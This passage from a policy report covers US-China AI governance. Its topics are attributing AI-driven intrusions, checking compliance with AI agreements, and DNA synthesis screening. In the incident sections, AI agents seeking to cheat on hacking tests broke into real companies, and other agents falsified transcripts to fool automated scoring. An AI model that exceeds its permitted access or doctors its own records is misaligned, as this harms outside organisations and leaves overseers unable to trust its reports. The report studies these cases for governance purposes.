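The victim may have enough evidence to show that AI was involved, but not to identify the attacker or the model. In May 2026 Google reported that hackers had used AI to build a tool for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Rob Joyce, the former NSA official who had accused China of breaking the 2015 pledge, called the evidence "the closest thing yet to a fingerprint at the crime scene", according to Quartz (2026). But eWeek's *Google Reports First AI-Built Zero-Day Exploit as Cyber Model Fears Grow* notes that Google named neither the hackers nor the model, though it did not think the model was Anthropic's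 Mythos or its own Gemini.

Governments are not well prepared to determine what caused an incident. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* (Egan and Nie, 2026) says the US government has no systematic way to tell whether AI or more conventional methods drove an attack. It cites the crash of Australia's online census in 2016, when people suspected foreign spies. Investigators took months to establish that a badly built system had failed under an amateur attack. Egan and Nie want a permanent US board to investigate AI incidents, with the power to demand evidence. The Trump administration dissolved the nearest equivalent, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in early 2025.

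### Intrusions that nobody ordered

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, announced that an intruder had entered its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself. The company had recovered a log of more than 17,000 events, but it didn't know who was responsible or whether the agent ran on a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or on an open-weight model. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

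Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had carried out the intrusion at Hugging Face. During a test of hacking skill, they had looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the case as evidence that AI agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". According to OpenAI (2026), Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and begun to reconstruct it by the time the two security teams made contact.

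The announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

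Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes it to a configuration error, and Fortune (2026) reports that Meta promised a full account once it had investigated. Google reported a case in September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) lists Google among the last leading developers to report a lapse. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems, and Google said it stopped after determining that they were real.

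| Developer | When its models got in (2026) | When the developer found out | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From about 10 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic (first three incidents) | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic (fourth incident) | January | August | September |
| Google | May | End of July | 18 September |

The delays matter as much as the intrusions. Apart from OpenAI, these developers took from several weeks to about seven months to learn what their models had done. Even at OpenAI, one team saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. Once Google knew, it felt that it did not have to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It made sure that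 the three companies knew.

In these cases, investigators have to establish separately which state was responsible and whether anyone intended the incident. Investigators of hacking can usually answer both questions by tracing the hackers to a government, because hiding in a water company's network for five years has to be deliberate. But tracing an intrusion to an American AI company doesn't show that anyone intended it.

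In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran one hacking test 122 times. It found that in 10 of those runs, its agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. A victim could have correctly traced this activity to the British government and still been wrong to conclude that the government had ordered an attack.

### What a developer's logs can settle

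A developer's logs can show what people asked a model to do, what it did, and the reasoning it wrote along the way. This is far better evidence of intention than outbreak investigators normally get. People directed the model against real targets in the Claude espionage case, but gave it a fictional target in the 2026 tests.

The logs still need interpretation. In July Anthropic said its models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation. By September it had revised that account, concluding that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own explanations. The revision did not change the central point for a diplomat, that no employee had chosen the victims. But if the US government had passed the July explanation to Beijing, it would have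 had to correct it six weeks later, and a suspicious listener might have taken the correction for a lie.

A search of the records can also miss incidents. Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 test runs and overlooked the fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Agents can also tamper with the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents in the Hugging Face case had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. The changes were small and seemed intended to fool the test's automatic scoring, not investigators. Most of the record was therefore still usable, but investigators can't assume that a machine-written log is complete and accurate.

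The developer also has an interest in the result, because an accident is embarrassing but an attack could be a crime. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents of AI agents misbehaving and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to its staff and records. The outside researchers at OpenAI, two of them from METR, had only six days on its premises, and the company could remove confidential material from their report. These arrangements may reassure Americans, but Chinese officials would probably see them as one American organisation vouching for another.

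### An American agent in a Chinese network

Suppose an American laboratory tests an AI agent's hacking skills on a fictional electricity company and mistakenly leaves the test connected to the internet. The agent finds a real power company in eastern China with the same name and enters its network to look for the answer to its task. It copies some passwords and files but damages nothing.

The Chinese engineers see thousands of actions in quick succession from rented servers in several countries. Like Hugging Face, they can probably tell that an AI agent is responsible, but not whose. Finding signs of an American model wouldn't help them much, because criminals and other governments can use one too. Their superiors would still see the United States as the obvious suspect. Mao had already answered questions about Pentagon plans to search Chinese power grids with AI, and an intruder who quietly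 collects passwords in a power network looks much like Volt Typhoon.

The laboratory might not know about the intrusion for weeks. Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into, which gave OpenAI something to compare with its own records. A Chinese power company would more likely report to the authorities and say nothing in public. Once the laboratory searched its records, it could reconstruct almost everything, including the instructions it gave, the time the agent entered and the files it copied. The instructions would look terrible, because they would tell the agent to break into a named electricity company.

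Washington could then give Beijing the times, the server addresses and a list of what the agent took. Chinese investigators could check these against their own logs, and a close match would show that the Americans had found the right agent. The match wouldn't prove that the intrusion was an accident, because an intelligence agency that had ordered it would have the same details. Washington could not prove that no agency was involved, or honestly promise that the laboratory had found every such case.

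A government could make its claim that an intrusion was an accident more believable by reporting it before the other side complains. A government that has secretly entered a rival's power grid loses that access by revealing it, so an early warning is hard to explain as a cover story. Evidence that the same test had also hit American companies would help, as would a full transcript showing the AI agent searching for a test answer of no use to a spy. The laboratory would have to reveal some secrets about its model and tests, and the longer it took to search its records, the less convincing the warning would be.

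Beijing could credibly report that an intrusion had happened, when it began and which addresses it came from, since the laboratory could check all of that. It could not credibly blame the NSA from those traces alone. Chinese officials would also hesitate to describe the affected systems in detail to the government they suspected of attacking them, but they could start with times and addresses. These reveal little about the power company but might be enough for an American laboratory to find the agent in its logs. Chinese state media have reported at least one accident of this kind calmly. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) gives Google's explanation without suggesting that Washington was behind the intrusions, though none of the companies was identified as Chinese.

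An agent built on a Chinese open-weight model and loose in an American network would be harder to explain. Whoever ran the agent might have logs, but that person could be anywhere. If Washington asked Beijing for an explanation, the Chinese developer could truthfully answer that it had no record of the agent, and the Americans would have no way to tell this from a refusal to help. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to investigate an intrusion into its own systems after commercial models refused to analyse the attack. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) takes this as a warning against judging models by their country of origin.

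## Whether compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

If a government secretly trained a model it had promised not to train, there would be no obvious victim to complain, unlike when an AI agent breaks into a company's network, so the other side would have to find the violation itself. Neither the BWC nor the 2015 cyber agreement has standing inspections. Inspectors could count chips and probably find the largest training runs, which is why supporters of AI limits think AI would be easier to inspect. But developers need fewer chips each year to reach a given level of ability, so a limit on the size of a training run could lose most of its value within about two years.

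### Why some technologies are easier to limit

Nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone can't explain why governments have limited missiles but not cyber weapons. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the American political scientists Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference with two measures they call distinguishability and integration.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use of a technology from a civilian one. It depends on what the technology looks like, how makers develop it, where owners deploy it and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. A spy can recognise a battleship in a shipyard by its heavy guns and armour, which cargo ships lack. But a vat that grows bacteria for a vaccine could also grow them for a weapon, so an inspector would have to go inside the plant to tell which it was doing.

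Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, but one at a drone factory might learn about power systems and production capacity that matter for many other products and that a rival could copy or plan to attack.

Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the host refuses to let them in. If a technology is widely used and its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones, catching a cheat requires inspection so close that it reveals too much. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". The table shows how they grade some of their cases, with AI added from their conclusion.

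| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely used | What governments agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since 1970 | Yes | Narrowly | Limits, with various checks |
| Warships | Yes | Widely | Limits that each side checked through its own intelligence |
| Nuclear technology | No | Narrowly | Limits, with intrusive inspections |
| Chemicals | No | Narrowly by armed forces, widely in the economy | A ban, with intrusive inspections |
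| Biology since 1953 | No | Narrowly by armed forces, widely in the economy | A ban, without inspections |
| Cyber weapons | No | Widely | No limits on the weapons |
| AI | No | Increasingly widely | No binding limits so far |

Two Cold War technologies illustrate the theory. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known launch centres. American analysts could tell them apart from a distance, and the two countries agreed to limit missiles without inspections.

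Satellites became harder to tell apart over the same period. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When the two countries discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove it wasn't a weapon. Three rounds of talks failed to produce a ban. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections needed to settle such questions could reveal too much about other military and civilian uses of space.

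Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies, some of which they split into periods, making 29 cases. They judged that 23 cases support it strongly, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none counts against it. They also graded the technologies and chose where the periods began, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks.

The theory also doesn't fully explain the difference between chemical and biological weapons. Both have the same grades on its two measures, yet only the chemical treaty has inspections. In an online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the two industries. Chemical companies already faced heavy regulation and had few valuable secrets left, so governments persuaded them to accept inspectors, while biotechnology companies fought inspections. This explanation is plausible, but it means nobody could have predicted the outcome from the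 two measures alone.

#### Where AI fits

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone and expect efforts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges". Any sign that an AI system is for military use will probably be hidden in its code. Governments will refuse to show each other that code, because it could reveal how their other weapons and their companies' products work. Focusing on chips instead of models doesn't obviously help, since their appendix gives semiconductors and high-performance computers the same grades as cyber weapons.

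An AI agreement could require both governments to declare every training run above a certain size, whether the run is for a chatbot or a targeting system. Inspectors would then only have to tell large runs from small ones, not military uses from civilian ones, which would make cheating much easier to detect. Inspections could still expose secrets, because the same data centre may serve paying customers, scientists and an intelligence agency.

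### Why the biological inspections failed

Negotiators faced both problems when they tried to add inspections to the BWC. From 1995 about 55 countries worked on a protocol under which members would declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits and allow investigations of suspected violations. In March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, issued a compromise text of about 200 pages. On 25 July the United States rejected it and said no changes would make it acceptable. According to NTI, Tóth decided it made no sense to go on without a country that had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries.

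#### The technical causes

Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, gave the reasons in a speech published as *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He said that the immediate ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so a limited number of recognisable plants make them and an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself, whereas almost any sizeable biological facility could do weapons work. He put the number of relevant sites in the United States alone in the thousands, if not tens of thousands.

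Limits on quantity don't help either, because microbes multiply. In *The BWC Protocol* (2004), Ward, a former deputy head of the American delegation, points out that equipment in a single room could produce enough of a biological agent for a devastating attack. A government wouldn't need a stockpile, because it could keep starter cultures, take over a legitimate factory and have large amounts within days.

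The Americans had held trial inspections between 1994 and 1996 at vaccine plants, university laboratories and their own biodefence sites, using inspectors unfamiliar with the sites. Zelicoff, another former delegate, describes the results in *An Impractical Protocol*. After general visits to legal sites, inspectors were less confident than before that the sites were obeying the treaty. A vaccine factory does nearly everything a weapons factory does except fill the weapons. Even small laboratories rarely kept central records of their organisms, so honest declarations contained errors that looked like cheating. Inspectors got clear answers only when they investigated a specific allegation that someone had used a weapon.

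Zelicoff opposed the compromise text and concedes that the trials were far from exhaustive. But UN inspectors in Iraq had a similar experience in the 1990s. Although they could go anywhere without notice and demand any document, their directors regretted that they had failed to uncover the full extent of the Iraqi programme.

#### The political causes

The countries also disagreed about trade secrets, biodefence and export controls, and better technology would not have settled those disputes.

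Mahley said that inspectors could infer valuable commercial information even from a factory's layout or capacity. Tucker, in *Biological Weapons Breakdown*, finds this exaggerated. Under the text, the United States would have received at most seven visits a year and could have limited what the visitors saw. The United States also had the largest declared biodefence programme and feared that describing it would expose sensitive information. This worry is harder to dismiss, because a country that reveals which diseases it can't yet defend against helps anyone planning an attack.

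Export controls divided rich countries from poorer ones. The United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on sales of biological equipment through an informal body, the Australia Group. Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted to abolish the group and make exporters sell to any member that promised peaceful use. Russia wanted the protocol to define permitted quantities of each agent. American negotiators suspected that this would make Russia's hidden programme legal. Russia and China tried to remove investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks from the protocol, although the outbreak in Sverdlovsk had been the first strong sign of Soviet cheating.

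Participants still disagree about who was to blame. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, cite statements made that week on behalf of more than 50 countries, which backed the text as the basis for a decision. That support fell short of accepting the text as a treaty. Tucker, reviewing a history by Jez Littlewood, who worked for the negotiations' secretariat, says 28 countries asked for 87 changes, some of them contradictory. Littlewood calls the United States "the principal cause" of the failure but says China, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia secretly welcomed it. China's complaint that Washington blocked inspections is therefore accurate about July 2001, but it leaves out China's own efforts to weaken them.

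The technical difficulties also can't explain the timing. Clinton's officials agreed to negotiate in 1994 and Bush's walked out in 2001, although both administrations doubted that anyone could verify the treaty. Clinton's officials thought imperfect checks would still deter some cheating, while Bush's thought they were worse than none.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that nuclear test talks stalled over a similar judgement in 1963. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides negotiated over inspections. Scientists couldn't calculate how many were needed, and the Soviet Union offered three a year while the United States wanted seven.

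AI chips avoid most of the technical problems that make biology hard to inspect. Zelicoff observed that successful treaties covered things that inspectors could count, see or measure, or that don't occur in nature. Chips can be counted, they don't reproduce, and only a few factories make them. But the political disputes would be almost the same. AI companies guard their methods as closely as drug companies do, and China would again ask for an end to export controls.

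### What inspectors could check in AI

The most detailed plan is *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation. It divides the job into four checks:

- that each declared model came from the training run its developer describes;
- that the model has the properties the agreement requires;
- that known data centres are not doing undeclared work;
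- that nobody has a large secret stock of chips.

A cheat will exploit whichever check is weakest, so inspectors need all four. Even perfect safety tests on declared models won't catch a dangerous model in a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Baker and colleagues aim only to cover projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and they don't expect most of their methods to catch anything smaller.

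#### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Each government would declare its chips. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed unnoticed. This method needs no new technology, so inspections could start now if governments let the inspectors in.

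The main weakness in checking compliance is the chips that factories have already shipped. The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could trace 98.5% of them, but that estimate comes from an untested plan. Chinese companies also make a growing share of the AI chips sold in China, so American sales records would miss those chips and inspectors would need access to Chinese factories.

A chip's location could also be checked remotely. Several servers at known places would each send the chip a signal and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within roughly 200 kilometres of the server. A government might prefer this to a visit because it would reveal only the chip's general area. But each chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and an owner who extracted the key could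 have another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection against this before governments could rely on the method.

#### Finding data centres

A government could cheat by training one model across several data centres, each too small for satellites to spot. Developers are getting better at this kind of distributed training. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors might therefore have to watch even fairly small data centres.

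Electricity use may reveal a large site, but it shows little about what the chips there are doing. A power meter can show that they are busy, but they could be training a new model or answering customers' questions. The two kinds of work often draw power in different patterns, which researchers could try to recognise. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult when a government is deliberately disguising one as the other.

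#### Checking what the chips did

Inspectors could ask the operator of each data centre to record every large computing job. They would then check that the records were true and that the unrecorded hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

Inspectors could check a training record by repeating part of the training. During training, a developer regularly saves a copy of the model's parameters. An inspector would pick two consecutive copies at random, start from the earlier one, run the recorded code on the recorded data and see whether the result matched the later copy. Repeating a few short stretches takes far less computing than repeating the whole run, and the developer can't know which stretches the inspector will choose.

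Several parts of this method are missing. Researchers still need tests that detect code and data designed to fool the inspector. Chips can give slightly different answers when they repeat the same calculation, so inspectors must allow for small mismatches without leaving room for fraud. The repeated calculation must also run on a computer that both governments trust not to leak the developer's secrets. Baker and colleagues list building such computers among the remaining tasks.

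A cruder method would make large training runs impractical instead of trying to detect them. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while chips running a finished model for users mostly receive and send text. Operators could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. The method would fail if developers learned to train models with much less communication between chips.

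#### Protecting secrets

All these checks give away some information about the country being checked. Daley points out that even records of only when chips were running could show how often a laboratory starts new experiments, how reliable a country's computers are and how fast it could expand in an emergency. A rival could also store the records and study them years later with better AI. A government that fears this will hand over less, which leaves the other side with more doubts and a reason to demand more. Better analysis helps spies as well as inspectors, so it can make an agreement harder to reach.

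Engineers are working on ways to confirm one fact about a country's AI work without revealing the rest. Some Nvidia chips already offer "confidential computing", which keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner while approved code runs. Two governments could use it to test a model without either seeing the other's secrets, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips would withstand an attack by a determined state. Another design would attach a sealed processor to each chip to compare the chip's work with the declared job. It would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one version would take less than two years to design and test. Baker and colleagues also propose devices that intercept the data passing between chips and check it for undeclared work.

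Separate devices have an advantage over features built into chips, because American and Chinese experts could examine a simple device together before anyone installed it. With built-in features, Beijing would have to trust security features designed by an American company, and Washington would have to trust those on Chinese chips. Chinese fears that the H200 might have been tampered with suggest that Beijing wouldn't trust the American ones.

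#### What exists now

The methods that are ready depend mostly on people and access.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Declared chips exist and stay where they are | Possible now, if governments allow access |
| Satellites and other intelligence | Large undeclared data centres | Available now, but small sites may escape notice |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Any kind of violation | Possible now, but results depend on who knows and who talks |
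| Confidential computing | A safety test used the right model | On sale, but probably not secure against a state |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The site can't train large models efficiently | Design, needing minor changes to equipment |
| Chips that report their location | Chips are where their owner says | Design, needing more secure chips |
| Repeating parts of a training run | The training record is true | Partly developed, with no jointly trusted computer |
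| Sealed processors and data taps | The chips did only declared work | Design |

Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could "eventually" verify rules on large AI projects through six largely independent approaches. They say the chip-based and device-based approaches will probably remain open to cheating until research advances. Scher and Thiergart are also hopeful, but they think the vast majority of the methods they review are years from use. Both reports assume that governments want an agreement badly enough to admit inspectors.

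*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, starts more cautiously. It makes pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which contributed to it. This is sensible, since a system that works only between friendly governments would be little use to Washington and Beijing.

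### How efficiency weakens a limit

Even perfect checks would only show that a country was obeying the rule as written. For example, a rule might limit a single training run to 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second if it runs at about 40% of its advertised maximum. At that rate, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so reaching the limit in that time would take about 29,000 chips.

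Developers also keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that this algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. The table shows how many chips a developer would then need to train a model as capable as the original in 100 days, both at that rate and at a slower threefold rate. The last column is based on a draw of 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and cooling.

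| Years after the limit is set | Chips needed if efficiency triples each year | Chips needed if it rises sixfold | Power needed if it rises sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 1 | 9,600 | 4,800 | 7 megawatts |
| 2 | 3,200 | 800 | 1 megawatt |
| 3 | 1,100 | 130 | 0.2 megawatts |

At the start, the project needs as much electricity as a town. Two years later, it needs only as much as a large office building might use. At 800 chips, it also falls below the "thousands" of chips that Baker and colleagues' methods are meant to detect. Newer chips would reduce these numbers further, because each performs more operations a second.

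The same change makes small gaps in the accounts matter more. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 240 million chip-hours in 100 days. If inspectors confirm that 200 million went to permitted work, 40 million are unaccounted for. That is too few for a violation, because a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million. A year later, training an equally capable model takes fewer than 12 million, so the same gap could hide three such training runs.

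#### How reliable is the sixfold estimate?

Ho and colleagues put results from many AI tests on a single scale and compared them with the amount of computing used to train each model. Developers often keep that amount secret, so outside researchers have to estimate it. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high.

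The sixfold rate would still be right if outsiders overestimated the computing behind old and new models equally, but it would be too low if they overestimated it more for recent models. The rate is also an average across many kinds of model and task, so it can't show exactly how many chips a particular government would need for a particular dangerous ability.

Kaplan also said that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable of their time. A treaty with that limit would have missed them even if everyone had complied. The overestimates suggest that outsiders, including inspectors, can't reliably work out the size of a training run from what a company publishes.

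Governments could lower the limit each year to keep up. At the sixfold rate, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would fall to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. But inspectors would have to cover every site with several hundred advanced chips, including many ordinary companies and universities. They would begin to face the problem Mahley saw with laboratories, which he thought were too numerous to list.

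Daley notes another gap in a limit on training runs. Developers can improve some models' results without any new training by giving them more computing time to work on each question.

Chips still matter. Kaplan called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need chips to try out new methods, and a country with more chips can run more copies of a model. Efficiency gains let a smaller project catch up with last year's best model, but a country with ten times as many chips can use the same gains to move further ahead. Knowing a rival's total number of chips would therefore be useful to a government even after a limit on single training runs had gone out of date.

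### Which rules remain checkable

A rule to declare all large stocks of advanced chips would be the easiest to check and would stay useful longest. Inspectors could verify most of it with visits and cameras. The rule wouldn't restrict anyone, but each government would know roughly how fast the other could train and run models. Military planners would probably resist, because an adversary could use a list of data centres to choose targets.

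Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could use the same checks to verify how Chinese buyers used American chips, it might sell them chips that it now withholds. This would give Beijing something it has asked for since Geneva, but with inspections attached, and Chinese scholars have already objected to "conditional approval".

Governments could partly check a rule that requires each side to declare training runs above a certain size. Daley's main example is a rule of this kind, which would give early warning of large runs without banning them. A warning system can tolerate more mistakes than a ban because, if one side hides a run, the other loses some notice but hasn't held back its own research. The two governments would still have to revise the threshold at least once a year, and 10²⁶ operations would already be too high.

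Whether compliance with safety testing rules can be checked depends on whether the public can use the model. American officials tested DeepSeek's model without China's help, so they could also check a promise that Chinese companies would make their public models refuse certain requests. To check a model that a company or the army kept to itself, inspectors would need access to it and proof that they were testing the version its owner used.

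An enforced ceiling on what models can do, as in Plan A, would need all four of Baker and colleagues' checks to work at once, as well as reliable tests of the models' abilities, and no government could verify such a ceiling today.

Limits on military use would be even harder to check. Many military tasks need only small models that can be trained on a few chips. Counting chips also couldn't show whether a government was keeping to the understanding Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting. Checking whether a human was involved in a military decision would require watching what happens in a command post, and neither army would let the other do that.

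For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what countries do instead of what they own. For example, the United States and China could promise not to use AI to damage each other's power grids. A country whose grid was attacked would see the effects without inspecting anyone's data centre, but only after the damage was done, and it would still have to establish who was responsible.

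The American mock inspections give this approach some support, because inspectors did best when investigating a particular allegation. After an AI incident, a government could use the planned incident channel to ask for a few specific records. Sharing those records would reveal far less than constant monitoring.

Governments could also test inspection methods together before agreeing on any limits. The negotiators of the treaty banning nuclear tests used detection methods that scientists from several countries had spent two decades developing. American and Chinese engineers could run similar trials on a small data centre that holds no secrets, with one team trying to hide a training run and the other trying to find it. They would have to work much faster than the nuclear scientists did, because if efficiency keeps rising sixfold a year, a method that can find a project with 5,000 chips will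 need to find one with about 800 a year later.

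## The part played by companies and laboratories

Companies employ most of the engineers who could run trial inspections of a data centre, and most of the people who find software flaws or make DNA to order. Governments therefore learn about many dangers from companies and depend on them to carry out what diplomats agree. In biology, scientists and companies have written safety rules without waiting for a treaty, but outside tests suggest that many DNA suppliers apply them badly. In AI, a government can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it can't recall copies that other people have already downloaded.

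### Companies that set the agenda

Mandiant published its report on the Shanghai hacking unit four months before Obama and Xi met at Sunnylands, which made it hard for either president to avoid discussing hacking. Governments have little control over the timing of such reports, because security companies can publish them whenever it suits their business.

Companies also decide whom to tell about flaws they find, although Beijing has tried to change that. A Chinese rule that took effect in September 2021 gives companies two days to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry. Later that year, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used on servers worldwide, and told the volunteers who maintain it. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it hadn't promptly reported the flaw to officials. American law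 has no such general requirement, so Chinese officials probably hear about more of what their companies find than American officials do. They could use that knowledge to repair systems or break into them.

In AI, a company's announcement helped to restart talks between the two governments. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for reviving official talks. On 24 April a US Treasury official said AI would be on the agenda for the Beijing summit. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* suggests that Washington also had a commercial motive, since if it made American companies wait for safety reviews, it would want Chinese companies to wait too.

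Anthropic also chose who could use Mythos to protect themselves. Its programme for defenders grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access. Chinese officials might reasonably have wanted to discuss that decision with the US government, but Anthropic had made it, not the government.

### Rules without a treaty

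China, later joined by Pakistan, had been proposing a model code of conduct for scientists to BWC members since the mid-2010s. The members didn't adopt one, so scientists wrote the Tianjin guidelines themselves. Under the ten short principles, scientists should, among other things, obey the law, weigh the risks of their work, train students in biosecurity and consider possible misuse before publishing results. A university can copy the principles into its own rules without asking either government.

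The principles are so broad that a careful laboratory could adopt all ten without changing its practices. Nobody appears to have published a count of the institutions that use them, or evidence that scientists who work under them behave differently. The guidelines show that American and Chinese scientists can agree on a text, but not that the text has made laboratories safer.

#### How DNA companies check orders

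DNA suppliers have more specific rules. A scientist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it to them. In 2002, researchers built the poliovirus genome from scratch for about $300,000. The same material would now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

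Companies that make DNA to order try to stop dangerous orders through what they call synthesis screening. They compare each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and they check the customer. If someone orders part of the smallpox virus, staff need to know whether the buyer is a vaccine laboratory or a person with no reason to have it. They can then send the DNA, ask more questions or refuse.

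Gene synthesis companies started screening before any government required it. They did so partly to help ensure that later government rules would be well-reasoned, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. In 2009, five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to check both orders and customers. GenScript, one of the five, has large operations in China, and the Chinese company BGI joined in 2017. An international technical standard followed in 2024, but countries don't have to adopt it.

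#### How many companies screen

Supporters' frequent claim that companies with about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis capacity already screen deserves little weight. The newsletter ChinaTalk used that figure in 2026, but the consortium's five founders had claimed the same share for themselves when they announced the consortium, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. The market has changed a great deal since that announcement.

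*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a global survey that found public evidence of screening at only 69 of more than 700 suppliers. The share of DNA that is screened could still be much higher if a few large companies make most of it and screen their orders. Some small suppliers may also screen without advertising it.

A company's promise to screen orders doesn't guarantee that its checks work. Zakaria and colleagues also describe a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 sent enough fragments to rebuild the genome, including 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test. Fragments are harder to recognise than a whole virus, so some companies may have checked the orders and missed the danger.

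According to the essay from the Institute for Progress, researchers have hotly debated the methods of one such test, but several unpublished tests also found the industry's screening inadequate. The essay's writers helped with one of those tests and work for Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds screening projects, and outsiders can't check the unpublished results. Researchers have therefore measured adoption and compliance to some extent, but not enough to answer the main question of how many orders go through a check that works. Many companies won't release data on their orders.

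#### China's share of the suppliers

China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, according to ChinaTalk. IFP reports that of the roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, 33% are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. A broader count, in *India's DNA synthesis landscape*, puts the United States first with 111 companies, followed by China with 77 and India with 31. None of these figures measures how much DNA each country sells.

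Even so, China's share matters, because an attacker refused by one supplier can try another. The Institute for Progress essay modelled this and found that screening achieves almost nothing when only a few suppliers do it. The benefit rises quickly once 50 to 60% take part, and the essay recommends aiming for more than 80%. By its count, if every supplier outside China screened and none in China did, coverage would reach only 67%.

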